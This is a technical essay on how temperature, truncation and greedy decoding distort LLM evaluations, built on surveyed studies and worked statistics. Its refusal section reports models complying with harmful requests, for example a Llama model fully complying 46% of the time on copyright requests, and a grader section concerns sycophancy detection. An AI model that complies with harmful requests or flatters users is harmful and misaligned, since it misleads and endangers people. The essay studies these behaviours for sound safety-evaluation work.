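Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, told GPT-4o that it was in a store to buy diapers and asked whether it would choose Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies cost 30 cents each, and the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents. The model answered 1,000 times at each price, with T = 1. It almost always chose Pampers when they cost less than 30 cents, and about half the time when they cost 34 cents. It always chose one of the two brands.

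They then fixed the price of Pampers at 31 cents and varied the temperature from 0 to 1.8, again with 1,000 runs at each setting. Pampers was the more common choice at that price, and the model chose it even more often below T = 1 than at T = 1. Above T = 1 the two shares moved closer together, and beyond 1.8 the replies became nonsense.

The paper gives these market shares only in a chart, but its fitted demand curve gives a rough idea of their size. The curve puts Pampers' share at about 89% when the price is 31 cents and T = 1. It misses the actual shares by six or seven points on average at three prices left out of the fit, including this one. By the odds rule, 89% would become about 98.5% at T = 0.5 and 76% at T = 1.8.

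The effect on price sensitivity, which is what a company would want from such a study, is easier to work out. In the fitted model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing Pampers over Huggies is

2.57 − 0.463 × (price of Pampers − price of Huggies)

with prices in cents. Sampling at temperature T divides this whole expression by T, so at T = 0.5 the 0.463 becomes 0.926. A one-cent price rise then cuts the odds of choosing Pampers by 60%, compared with 37% at T = 1. The company would conclude that its customers are twice as sensitive to price as the model's learned distribution implies. With greedy decoding the demand curve becomes a cliff, since the model always buys one brand until the price passes the point of indifference and then always buys the other.

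This calculation treats the choice as a single token, but GPT-4o usually wrote a few words first. After "I would choose", it picked Pampers 58% of the time, and after "I would choose to buy", 89% of the time. Those figures pool all 16 prices, so the wording may not cause the whole difference. Still, temperature sharpens the choice of wording as well as the choice of brand, and the wording can affect which brand the model picks. Sun and Zhang point out that this can bias even the probabilities the model gives the two brands when it reaches the brand name.

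Making the model answer in one word removes that complication, but it also made the demand curve steeper, so the format itself changed the model's choices.

### Random draws at five temperatures

A brand choice has no correct frequency, so the diaper study can show that the shares change but not which setting makes them most realistic. *UnpredictaBench* instead has 448 problems that each call for one random outcome whose correct distribution is known. Some problems name a distribution, some describe a situation, such as an inspection that finds a random number of faulty parts, and others give a short program that draws random numbers, and the model has to say what it might print. The model answers each problem 100 times in separate conversations, and the researchers compare its answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution.

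The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the model's answers with the correct draws. For any value x, a certain share of each set is no larger than x, and the test measures the largest difference between the two shares across all values of x. KS@100 is the percentage of problems on which that gap is small enough to pass. With these sample sizes and the benchmark's threshold, the model fails a problem if the gap exceeds about 22 percentage points, which is a lenient standard.

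Temperature can change a model's score on a test of simulating a fair coin. If the model's learned distribution is 60% heads, it is 10 points away from 50% at T = 1 and will nearly always pass. At T = 0.1, the odds of heads rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 58 to 1, so the model answers heads 98% of the time and fails.

The researchers ran three models at five temperatures on the text and code problems. The table gives the average KS@100 for the two groups.

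| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 5.2% | 20.0% | 34.2% | 39.6% | 39.4% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3.1% | 11.3% | 19.2% | 19.3% | 17.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7, a common default, reduces Nemotron's score by 14 points, or about two-fifths. On many accuracy benchmarks, the effect of the same temperature change would be hard to detect.

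OLMo, the weakest of the three, gains only 7 points over the whole range, while Nemotron gains 34. One likely reason is that OLMo has often learned the wrong distribution, which flattening can't correct. On one problem the correct values extend well beyond 20, but nearly all of OLMo's answers are close to zero. Temperature preserves the ranking of one-token answers, so raising it can spread out such a distribution but can't move its peak.

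The paper's results don't really support its explanation for weak models' smaller gains, which is that higher temperatures make them give more answers outside the possible range. A distance measure that is sensitive to far-off values improved slightly for OLMo, from 28.4 to 27.5, as the temperature rose. Weak models also don't gain less by every standard. Between T = 1 and T = 1.5, OLMo's score rose by 44% of its starting value and Nemotron's by 15%.

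It is also unclear whether temperatures above one bring the answers closer to the correct distributions overall. The paper's third measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the shapes of two distributions, and it got worse for all three models with every increase in temperature. For Nemotron it rose from 0.32 at T = 0.1 to 0.45 at T = 1.5. A better KS@100 at T = 1.2 also wouldn't make 1.2 the right setting for studying what a model has learned, because the target here is the correct distribution, and extra randomness can partly compensate for a model that has become overconfident.

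Most models do badly even at T = 1. On the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5%, although both scored about 98% when the test used only two answers per problem. Sampling at T = 1 doesn't sharpen a model's probabilities, so the low scores must come mainly from the probabilities the models learned.

### Ratings that barely move

Temperature made much less difference in a study of emotional norms. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to answer as a European American, a Mexican or a Chilean. The models rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of twelve emotions in four everyday situations, such as doing well in an exam. Each model answered every prompt 190 times at its default temperature. The researchers then repeated the test at the highest temperature that still gave coherent replies, which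 was 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 and 1 for Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 32B.

To measure variety, they calculated an effective number of ratings:

N = exp(−sum_i p_i log p_i)

Here p_i is the share of replies that give rating i. N is 1 if the model always gives the same rating and 6 if it uses all six ratings equally. For the European American persona, N averaged 2.8 across the models at their default settings, compared with 4.9 for human participants. Raising the temperature changed N by less than 0.3 for every persona in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen, N rose by 3.4 for the European American persona, but the model's answers then matched the human patterns less well.

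The odds rule predicts small shifts when one answer already has nearly all the probability. If a model gives a rating of 5 with 99.9% probability at temperature 1, and a rating of 4 otherwise, it will answer 5 at least 99% of the time at any temperature up to 1.5. Some of these prompts were even more one-sided. When the European American persona rated positive emotions after a personal setback, every model gave the same rating in every reply. Post-training often produces this kind of certainty, as in the tuned Gemma model that nearly always picked 17 as its random number. Evenly split answers are also stable. Results are most likely to shift when a model has a clear preference but still gives other answers a substantial probability.

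Bhattacharyya and colleagues understate the effect of temperature. The GPT model accepted only its default temperature, so its two sets of results probably differ only by chance. For Mistral, they compared five temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and concluded that the differences were minimal in practice. That is right between 0.7 and 1.0, where answers to only one of the 48 prompts for the Chilean persona shifted by more than the paper's threshold for a negligible effect. Between 0.2 and 2.0, however, answers to 23 of those 48 prompts did, as did answers to 25 of the 48 for the Mexican persona.

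Their statistical test is also unsuitable, because it checks whether ratings tend to be higher at one temperature than at another, whereas temperature mainly affects how spread out they are. If a model gives a rating of 4 in 80% of its replies at T = 1, and ratings of 3 and 5 in 10% each, these shares become 59%, 21% and 21% at T = 2. The share of replies other than 4 doubles, but the average is still 4 and the test would not detect the change.

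### Refusals of harmful requests

Safety evaluations often send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) checked how much the result depends on that single reply. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 requests from two public test sets, five times at each of four temperatures. The requests had no added text designed to get past a model's safeguards. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose five replies at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

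| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| T = 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| T = 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| T = 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

With greedy decoding, the first row should be all zeros. Larsen attributes the changes in that row to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processors and to inconsistent labelling. The share of requests whose labels changed was 6 to 19 percentage points higher at T = 1 than at T = 0. Some of that increase may also come from the labelling, since more varied replies are probably harder to label consistently.

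These rates don't show how likely a model is to comply with a given request. If every reply had a 5% chance of getting an unusual label, five replies would disagree on about 23% of requests. The rate would also be about 23% if the model were evenly split between two labels on a quarter of the requests and certain about the rest. If refusal were a choice between two tokens, lowering T from 1 to 0.3 would reduce the rate almost to zero in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. Llama's rate fell from 23.6% to 12.7%, which suggests a mixture of the two.

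The consistency of Llama's replies depended heavily on the kind of request. Among its 20 replies to each request, the most common label covered 99% of the replies to requests about self-harm but only 57% of those to requests for copyrighted material. The model complied fully with the copyright requests 46% of the time. Self-harm refusals would therefore look stable at almost any setting, while a single reply to a copyright request is a poor guide to the model's next answer.

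Higher temperatures did not make the models more compliant on average. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that replies at this temperature may be too incoherent to help. Averaging across requests could also explain the result, as it did for accuracy scores. A higher temperature makes compliance rarer on requests that a model usually fulfils, which can outweigh the increase on those it usually refuses.

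For Llama, a single reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. Larsen therefore recommends one reply per request under greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures. This is sound advice for reproducing a verdict at the same setting, but it could mislead an evaluator who wants to know how a product behaves at T = 1. A model that complies with a request in 30% of its replies at T = 1 may refuse every time under greedy decoding, and an evaluator relying on a single greedy reply would then miss the compliance, even though the result is reproducible.

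Five replies are also too few to find rare compliance. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time at T = 1, there is a 95% chance that none of the five replies complies. A lower temperature usually makes such replies rarer.

### Memorised text

When a request is for copyrighted text, it also matters whether the model can reproduce the passage word for word. A common test gives the model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether the next 50 tokens match the original. The learned probability of a match is the product of the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens. Greedy decoding gives a yes or no instead, because it reproduces the passage only if the correct token is the most likely one at all 50 steps.

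That verdict can be wrong in either direction. The table compares two invented passages with only two possible tokens at each step. In the first, every correct token has a probability of 95%. In the second, 49 correct tokens have a probability of 99.9%, but one has a probability of only 40%, so the incorrect token is slightly more likely at that step.

| Chance of reproducing all 50 tokens | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
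|---|---|---|---|
| Every token at 95% | 8% | 87% | 100% |
| 49 tokens at 99.9%, one at 40% | 38% | 31% | 0% |

A greedy test would count only the first passage as memorised, but at T = 1 the model would reproduce the second about five times as often. The share of passages that a greedy test finds may therefore be higher or lower than what users will see at other settings.

Repeated attempts make the difference larger. If the model reproduces a passage in one reply out of 1,000 at T = 1, a user who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. This is the pass@k formula, applied to copied passages instead of correct solutions. A greedy test can't distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from zero, though whether that rate matters depends on how many people use the model and how much harm a single copy does.

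### Models as graders

Most of these studies need the replies to be labelled, often by another language model with its own temperature. The choice of grader can matter as much as the settings. When Larsen graded the same replies with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of requests on which Llama-3.1-8B's label changed at least once in 20 replies rose from 27% to 32%.

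Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the grader's temperature in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. Their grader scored replies from −10 to +10 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. They took ten replies from each of three sets, which a model had written to be strongly unsycophantic, neutral and strongly sycophantic. The grader scored each of the 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The table gives the standard deviation of the five scores, and the correlation between the ranking by average score and the intended level of sycophancy.

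| Grader's temperature | Average spread | Median spread | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.88 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.89 |
| T = 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The average spread grew about fifteenfold, but the ranking hardly changed. The median shows that the noise was concentrated in some replies. At T = 0.5, at least half the replies got the same score all five times, so the others must have varied by considerably more than 0.59 on average.

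The steady ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three groups were easy to tell apart. In the larger set that Bohacek and colleagues drew the 30 replies from, the average scores at the three levels were −9.2, 6.0 and 9.5. Averaging five scores with a spread of 1 leaves an error of about 0.45, which is far too small to mix up most of these replies. But an error of that size could easily reverse the order of two replies that differ by half a point, and comparisons between similar models often depend on differences that small.

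Random scoring errors mostly average out over a large evaluation. If the error in each score is typically about 1 point, the average over 1,000 replies will typically be off by only about 0.03 points. Scoring errors matter much more when the evaluator counts how often a rare behaviour occurs. If ten of 10,000 replies are harmful, and a grader catches all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag about 110 replies, and the evaluator might report a rate eleven times too high.

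Lowering the grader's temperature might fix this, depending on how the false flags arise. If every harmless reply has a 1% chance of a false flag, and the verdict is a single token, grading at T = 0.5 would leave about one false flag instead of about 100. But if the grader has a 100% chance of flagging 100 particular harmless replies, it will flag them at any temperature.

A low temperature is easier to justify for a grader than for the model under test, because the evaluator wants consistent verdicts and isn't trying to learn how the grader's verdicts are distributed. But it can greatly change how many borderline replies are counted as harmful. If the grader would call each of 1,000 such replies harmful 40% of the time at T = 1, the evaluator would count about 400 harmful replies at that setting and none under greedy decoding. Someone would have to check a sample of the replies by hand to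 find out which count is closer to the truth.

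## How can the learned distribution be estimated accurately?

Many evaluators lower the temperature to reduce noise. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, favours T = 0 because it removes most of the variation between runs. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), a system for grading creative work, uses T = 0.2 for its AI judges because their scores varied least at that temperature. A low temperature makes repeated runs agree more closely but doesn't necessarily make a score more accurate.

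### Does a lower temperature reduce noise?

A benchmark score is noisy for two reasons. The model's replies vary, and another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Let p be the model's success rate on a question at T = 1, and suppose the evaluator draws K replies to each question. The variance of one question's score is

Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K

where E stands for the average over questions. The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the sampling of replies, so extra replies shrink only the second. Dividing the total by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the error in the benchmark score.

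If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(p) is 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6, so the variance is 0.25 with one reply per question and 0.10 with ten. If each question is a single-token choice between two answers, greedy decoding turns every rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. This reduces E[p(1 − p)] to 0 but triples Var(p) to 1/4, so the variance is 0.25 again. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for 100 questions.

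| | From sampling replies | From the choice of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, one reply each | 4.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| T = 1, ten replies each | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The greedy test's score would vary as much from one set of 100 questions to another as a score based on one reply per question at T = 1. The test looks precise because repeating it on the same questions gives nearly the same score every time, although *M-GATE* and *ReasonBENCH* (2025) both note that some variation remains.

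This example comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which advises leaving the temperature alone unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature. Miller's second example shows that greedy decoding can also bias the score. If the questions' success rates are spread evenly between one third and 1, the average score at T = 1 is 67%. Three quarters of the questions have a rate above one half, so the greedy score is 75%. With 100 questions, greedy decoding has a slightly smaller standard error than one reply per question at T = 1 (4.3 points against 4.7), but the reduction is too small to justify a bias of 8 points.

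Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same shift in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise in comparisons between models came from sampling at T = 0.8 but from the choice of questions at T = 0.2. The total noise was similar at both temperatures. Wang points out that averaging several replies or fixing the random seed doesn't change the expected score, but lowering the temperature does. Averaging also makes the estimate more accurate, while fixing the seed only makes the run repeatable.

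The choice of questions doesn't matter if the evaluator cares only about the questions in the test. NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. For the benchmark's own questions, greedy decoding has almost no noise, but it estimates the learned probabilities poorly. In the evenly spread example, the root-mean-square difference between the greedy result for a question and its learned success rate is 29 points. Two draws per question at T = 1 would give the same error, and ten would cut it to 13 points. Repeating the greedy run would not reduce it.

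### The case for greedy decoding

*Entropy Regularization* (2026) makes the best opposing argument. If one training method sharpens a model's probabilities more than another, its sampled score at a fixed temperature may rise even if the model's preferred answers are the same, so the comparison mixes up ability with sharpness. Greedy decoding avoids this, because dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which token is most probable.

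This is a good reason to report a greedy score when comparing training methods. In Wang's example, the sampled score could mislead because if one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 90% of the time, a majority vote over enough replies brings both to 100%. But sharpening is a real change in the learned distribution, so a method that can't detect it is unsuitable for studying that distribution.

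Greedy decoding can also add noise. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) trained the same models several times with different random seeds and compared their scores. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the scores differed between seeds by 0.4 to 1.0 points with four sampled replies per problem at T = 0.6, and by 2.7 to 9.6 points with one greedy reply. Averaging four replies instead of using one would at most halve the spread, so it can't explain most of the gap. The paper attributes the larger differences to the looping described earlier. For Qwen2.5-Math, the other model tested, the average scores under the two methods were within 1.7 points of each other.

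### Repeated draws at temperature one

The most direct way to estimate the learned distribution is to draw many replies at T = 1, with truncation off, and count the answers. This method works for answers of any length, including those that follow written reasoning, and requires only text from the interface.

The main drawback is that rare answers need many draws. If an answer has probability p, the standard error of its observed share in n draws is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows how many draws give a 95% chance of seeing an answer at least once, and how many give a 95% margin of error equal to a fifth of its probability (for example, 0.8% to 1.2% for a 1% answer).

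| Learned probability | To see it once | To measure it within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 860 |
| 1% | 300 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 960,000 |

The last column amounts to nearly 100 occurrences of a rare answer, however rare it is.

The usual 95% interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small counts. If an answer never comes up, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and implies that the answer is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations and found that such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations, and less often with fewer. They studied small benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to repeated replies to one prompt.

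They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

[s + z²/(2n) ± z × sqrt(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the observed share and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If an answer comes up once in 100 replies, the usual interval runs from −1% to 3%, while Wilson's runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. If it never comes up in 1,000 replies, Wilson's upper limit is 0.38%. The rule of thumb used earlier gives 0.3% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

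### More replies or more questions?

When results are averaged over many questions, ten replies to each of 100 questions should not be treated as 1,000 independent observations, because replies to the same question share its difficulty. In the evenly spread example, doing so gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The correct figure is 3.2 points if the average is meant to apply to new questions, and 1.3 points if it is meant to apply only to the same 100.

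Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this mistake on 99 recent programming problems, with 16 models and five runs per problem for each of two prompts. Intervals that pooled all the runs were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems. The remedy is to average the replies to each question, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

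Extra replies helped much less in this study than in the evenly spread example. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval for new problems by 14%, compared with 42% in the example. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little sampling noise to remove. But the study used T = 0.3 for most models, and a low temperature pushes success rates towards 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues say the result may not hold at the higher temperatures common in pass@k studies.

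Wang found that repetition helped more, partly because the temperatures were higher and partly because the comparisons were paired, meaning both models answered the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so taking the difference on each question cancels much of the noise from the choice of questions. Most of the remaining noise comes from sampling, and averaging over repeated replies can reduce it. According to Wang's figures for HumanEval, two models typically have to differ by 11 points for the result to be significant with one reply per question and no pairing, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

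If new questions cost nothing, the best use of a fixed number of replies is to ask each question once. When questions are expensive, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of replies to each as

K = sqrt( E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p) × cost of a question / cost of a reply )

In the evenly spread example the first ratio is 2, so if a question costs 50 times as much as a reply, K should be 10. In their data the ratio was about 0.28, which would make K about 4.

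These quantities have to come from a pilot run, and the spread of observed success rates overstates Var(p) when K is small. If every question had a success rate of exactly 50%, the rates observed from five replies each would still have a variance of 0.05. Wang corrects for this by subtracting the average of s(1 − s)/(K − 1), where s is the share of correct replies to a question. In this example the correction averages 0.05, so the corrected estimate averages zero, the true value of Var(p).

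None of this applies to an evaluator who wants the answer distribution for one particular prompt. Adding more questions doesn't help estimate that distribution, so the evaluator should sample every reply from that prompt.

### Reading the probabilities directly

If the answer is one token, the evaluator often doesn't need to sample. Many interfaces can return log-probabilities, and raising e to the power of a log-probability gives the probability. A value of −0.51 means 60%, and −4.61 means 1%. One call can therefore replace the 9,500 draws needed to estimate the probability of a 1% answer. For a benchmark, reading the probability of the correct token removes the sampling term from the variance formula. Miller recommends this whenever an evaluation doesn't need written reasoning.

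The method can also measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling. In *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a question on vLLM's forum, a user lists the probabilities of 20 tokens at one step. The first has 99.98%, the second 0.018% and the third about one in 35 billion.

The evaluator has to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes". Some of these tokens may be missing from vLLM's output, because it lists at most 20 per position unless the operator raises the limit. A missing token can still have some probability, but no more than the last token listed.

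The evaluator also needs to know whether the values were calculated before or after temperature is applied. According to vLLM's documentation, version 1 returns the values from before temperature by default, so an evaluator can read the learned probabilities of the first token even when the software samples text at T = 0.5. The logprobs-mode setting can switch to "processed" values, which include the effects of temperature, top-k and top-p. The documentation lists the default as a change from the previous version, so older records may follow a different convention.

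A simple test can show whether an undocumented interface computes log-probabilities before or after applying temperature. The test is to send the same prompt at T = 1 and T = 0.5 and compare the log-probabilities of the same two tokens at the first position. If the gap between them doubles at T = 0.5, they are computed after temperature is applied, and if it stays the same, they are computed before.

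### When the first token is not the answer

Reading the first token's probabilities works only if the model answers straight away. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave 414 opinion-survey questions to six instruction-tuned models and compared the most likely option letter at the first token with the answer in the full reply. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two disagreed on up to 66% of the questions. Many of its replies opened with a phrase such as "Sure" or were refusals. Asking the model to start with a single letter usually reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it. These are old models, and the larger Llama 2 models did much better, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the problem can still arise in any model that doesn't begin with its answer.

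Rescaling the first-token probabilities of the option letters to sum to one can give an estimate that is far off. Suppose a model starts its reply with an option letter 5% of the time and with "Sure" the other 95%. It picks C in 80% of the replies that start with a letter, but in only 10% of those that start with "Sure". The rescaled estimate for C is 80%, while its true share is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5%. Evaluators can catch this error by checking the letters' total probability before rescaling. Here the total is 5%, so the estimate describes a small and unusual share of the replies. If the total were 99%, the other replies could hardly change the result.

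For replies with a few words before the answer, Sun and Zhang propose drawing several full replies, finding the token in each that settles the choice, and averaging the probabilities at that point instead of counting the choices. They prove that this average converges to the same value as the count if the text is drawn at T = 1 without truncation, and that it never has a higher variance. The text still needs to be drawn at T = 1 even if the probabilities are read before temperature is applied, because of the wording bias described earlier.

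In a brand-choice study with GPT-4o, counting the model's choices gave a variance of 0.1109 per reply, while using its probabilities gave 0.0046. Counting would therefore need about 24 times as many replies to estimate the brand shares equally well. To estimate price sensitivity, it would need up to 20 times as many replies with GPT-4o and about six times as many with the newer GPT-5.2.

Averaging the answer probabilities instead of counting answers saves more replies when the answer is still uncertain as the model reaches the answer token. After long reasoning, little uncertainty usually remains. Suppose half of a model's reasoning texts lead to "yes" with a probability of 99%, and the other half with a probability of 1%. Counting answers gives a variance of 0.25 per reply, and averaging the probabilities gives 0.24. The evaluator needs only 4% fewer replies for the same precision, because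 nearly all the variation comes from which reasoning the model writes.

For a reasoning model, the evaluator still has to draw many complete replies at T = 1. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the probability of an answer given immediately from its probability after reasoning, and skipping the reasoning would not measure the second. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines a separate answer distribution after each token of the reasoning, so a probability measured partway through the reasoning applies only to that point in that particular reply.

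### Correcting data from another temperature

Old results collected at a low temperature are sometimes still usable. For a choice between two single-token answers, the odds rule works in reverse:

learned odds = (observed odds)^T

If "yes" came up in 69.2% of replies at T = 0.5, its observed odds were 2.25 to 1. The square root of those odds is 1.5 to 1, so the learned probability is 60%.

When two answers have similar probabilities, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from direct sampling at T = 1, because sharpening magnifies small preferences and makes them easier to measure. With 1,000 draws from the 60/40 question, the standard error is 0.8 points after correction from T = 0.5, compared with 1.5 points at T = 1. But for an answer with a 1% probability, reaching a given precision takes about 24 times as many draws at T = 0.5 as at T = 1.

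A count of zero shows how much information about rare answers is lost. In each row of the table, an evaluator has made 1,000 draws without seeing the answer, which puts an upper bound of 0.3% on its sampled rate. The right-hand column applies the correction to that bound.

| Temperature of the draws | Upper bound on the learned probability |
|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.3% |
| T = 0.7 | 1.7% |
| T = 0.5 | 5.2% |
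| T = 0.3 | 15% |

A safety report of "no cases in 1,000 replies" at T = 0.5 is therefore compatible with a learned rate of one in 20.

With more than two single-token answers, the evaluator raises each observed share to the power T and rescales the results to sum to one. For the pets at T = 0.5, the square roots of 78.3%, 19.6% and 2.2% rescale to the original 60%, 30% and 10%. Combining dog and cat into one "not rabbit" answer before the correction would give rabbit 13%. Combining the other answers can only raise the estimate for the rare one, so the bounds in the table still hold when there are several alternatives. They fail if the rare answer has several openings. With ten equally likely openings, the bound at T = 0.5 rises from 5% to 15%.

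The correction can also give the wrong majority when an answer can be worded in several ways. In the earlier example with six openings for no, "Yes" had a learned probability of 40% but came up 73% of the time at T = 0.5. Applying the two-answer formula to 73% gives 62%, which is still a majority for yes.

### Importance weights for longer texts

Importance weighting can correct longer answers, because it works on each text instead of on the totals. A text x sampled at temperature T gets the weight

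w(x) = p(x) / p_T(x)

where p(x) is its learned probability and p_T(x) is its probability under token-level sampling at T. Each is a product over the tokens. To estimate the learned rate of an answer, the evaluator adds up the weights of the replies that give it and divides by the total number of replies. Writing h(x) = 1 for texts that give the answer and 0 for the rest, the expected result is

sum_x p_T(x) × [p(x) / p_T(x)] × h(x) = sum_x p(x) h(x)

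which is the learned rate.

In the example with six openings for no, "Yes" has a weight of 0.4/0.727 = 0.55, and each opening for no has a weight of 0.1/0.045 = 2.2. Out of 1,000 replies at T = 0.5, about 727 say yes and 273 mean no. The weighted totals are 400 and 600, which restores the original 40% for yes that the two-answer formula did not recover.

Calculating the weights requires the probability of every token before and after temperature is applied. Anyone with the model's parameters can compute both by feeding the saved text back through the model.

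The cost of the correction is that a few heavily weighted texts may dominate the result. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The 1,000 weighted yes-or-no replies are equivalent to about 650 independent draws at T = 1. This number falls quickly as texts get longer, because the weights multiply. The table shows approximately how many independent draws 1,000 texts would be equivalent to if each token were a choice between two options with learned probabilities of 90% and 10%.

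| Tokens in each text | T = 0.9 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 995 | 920 | 610 |
| 10 | 950 | 440 | 7 |
| 100 | 580 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

Real text has many nearly certain tokens that barely affect the weights, so the decline per token is usually slower. The evaluator can also leave out the weights of all tokens after the one that determines the answer, since they only add noise. Even so, the correction is unlikely to give accurate estimates from long reasoning texts sampled at T = 0.5. The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high, because it is calculated only from the texts that were sampled. If the sample contains none of the rare texts with the largest weights, the remaining weights may be nearly equal.

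### Why truncated and greedy data cannot be corrected

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) states that importance weighting requires every text with a positive learned probability to also have a positive probability of being sampled. Changing only the temperature meets this condition, but truncation and greedy decoding don't.

In the earlier 99/1 choice with T = 1 and top-p at 0.95, every reply gives the first answer and has a weight of 0.99/1 = 0.99. The weights average 0.99 instead of 1, which shows that truncation removed 1% of the probability, but not which answers it belonged to. The loss grows with the length of the text. If truncation removes 4% of the probability at each step, the 100-token texts that can still appear have less than 2% of the learned probability in total.

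*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands models recommend, gives the probabilities for sampling with both temperature and top-p. The importance weights must also include the rescaling after truncation. With the right weights, an evaluator can recover the relative frequencies of the surviving texts, if there are enough of them. A zero count for an answer that truncation removed is almost no evidence about its learned probability, however many replies the evaluator draws.

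Greedy decoding, the extreme case, produces one text, whose weight is its learned probability. The greedy reply is "yes" whether the model gives "yes" a probability of 51% or 99%. Estimating the distribution therefore requires going back to the model to read its probabilities or sample new replies.

The rate of a rare behaviour can be estimated from replies sampled outside the model's ordinary distribution. Angell and colleagues sampled from altered versions of a model that produced harmful replies more often, then used importance weights to estimate the original model's rate. They mixed the altered and original models so that every possible text could still appear. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling at T = 1 with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it suits open models and developers' own tests.

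## What can an evaluator still set, and what should the report say?

Anyone who runs an open model can set T = 1 and turn truncation off to sample its learned distribution. The providers of many leading closed models have withdrawn both controls, so evaluators must use the providers' settings, often without knowing what they are.

### What the providers allow

Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Opus 5 sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Most of Anthropic's code libraries still define these fields, so an old evaluation script can pass its automatic checks and then fail on its first request.

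Google withdrew the controls in stages. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended keeping the temperature at 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse results, especially in complex mathematics and reasoning. Google then deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k with Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Its interface ignores these settings for both models and will return an error for later generations. For more consistent output, Google suggests that developers write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing instructions that accompany every request. These rules aren't a substitute for temperature, because changing the instruction changes the probabilities the model computes.

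OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so evaluators can't set their temperature or read their log-probabilities. Three other GPT-6 models, including GPT-6 Luna, offer it. Evaluators can set Luna's temperature, but only with reasoning off, so the results may not apply to users who leave reasoning on.

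| Models | What happens to a custom temperature or top-p |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | Error |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Accepted, but Google advises T = 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored |
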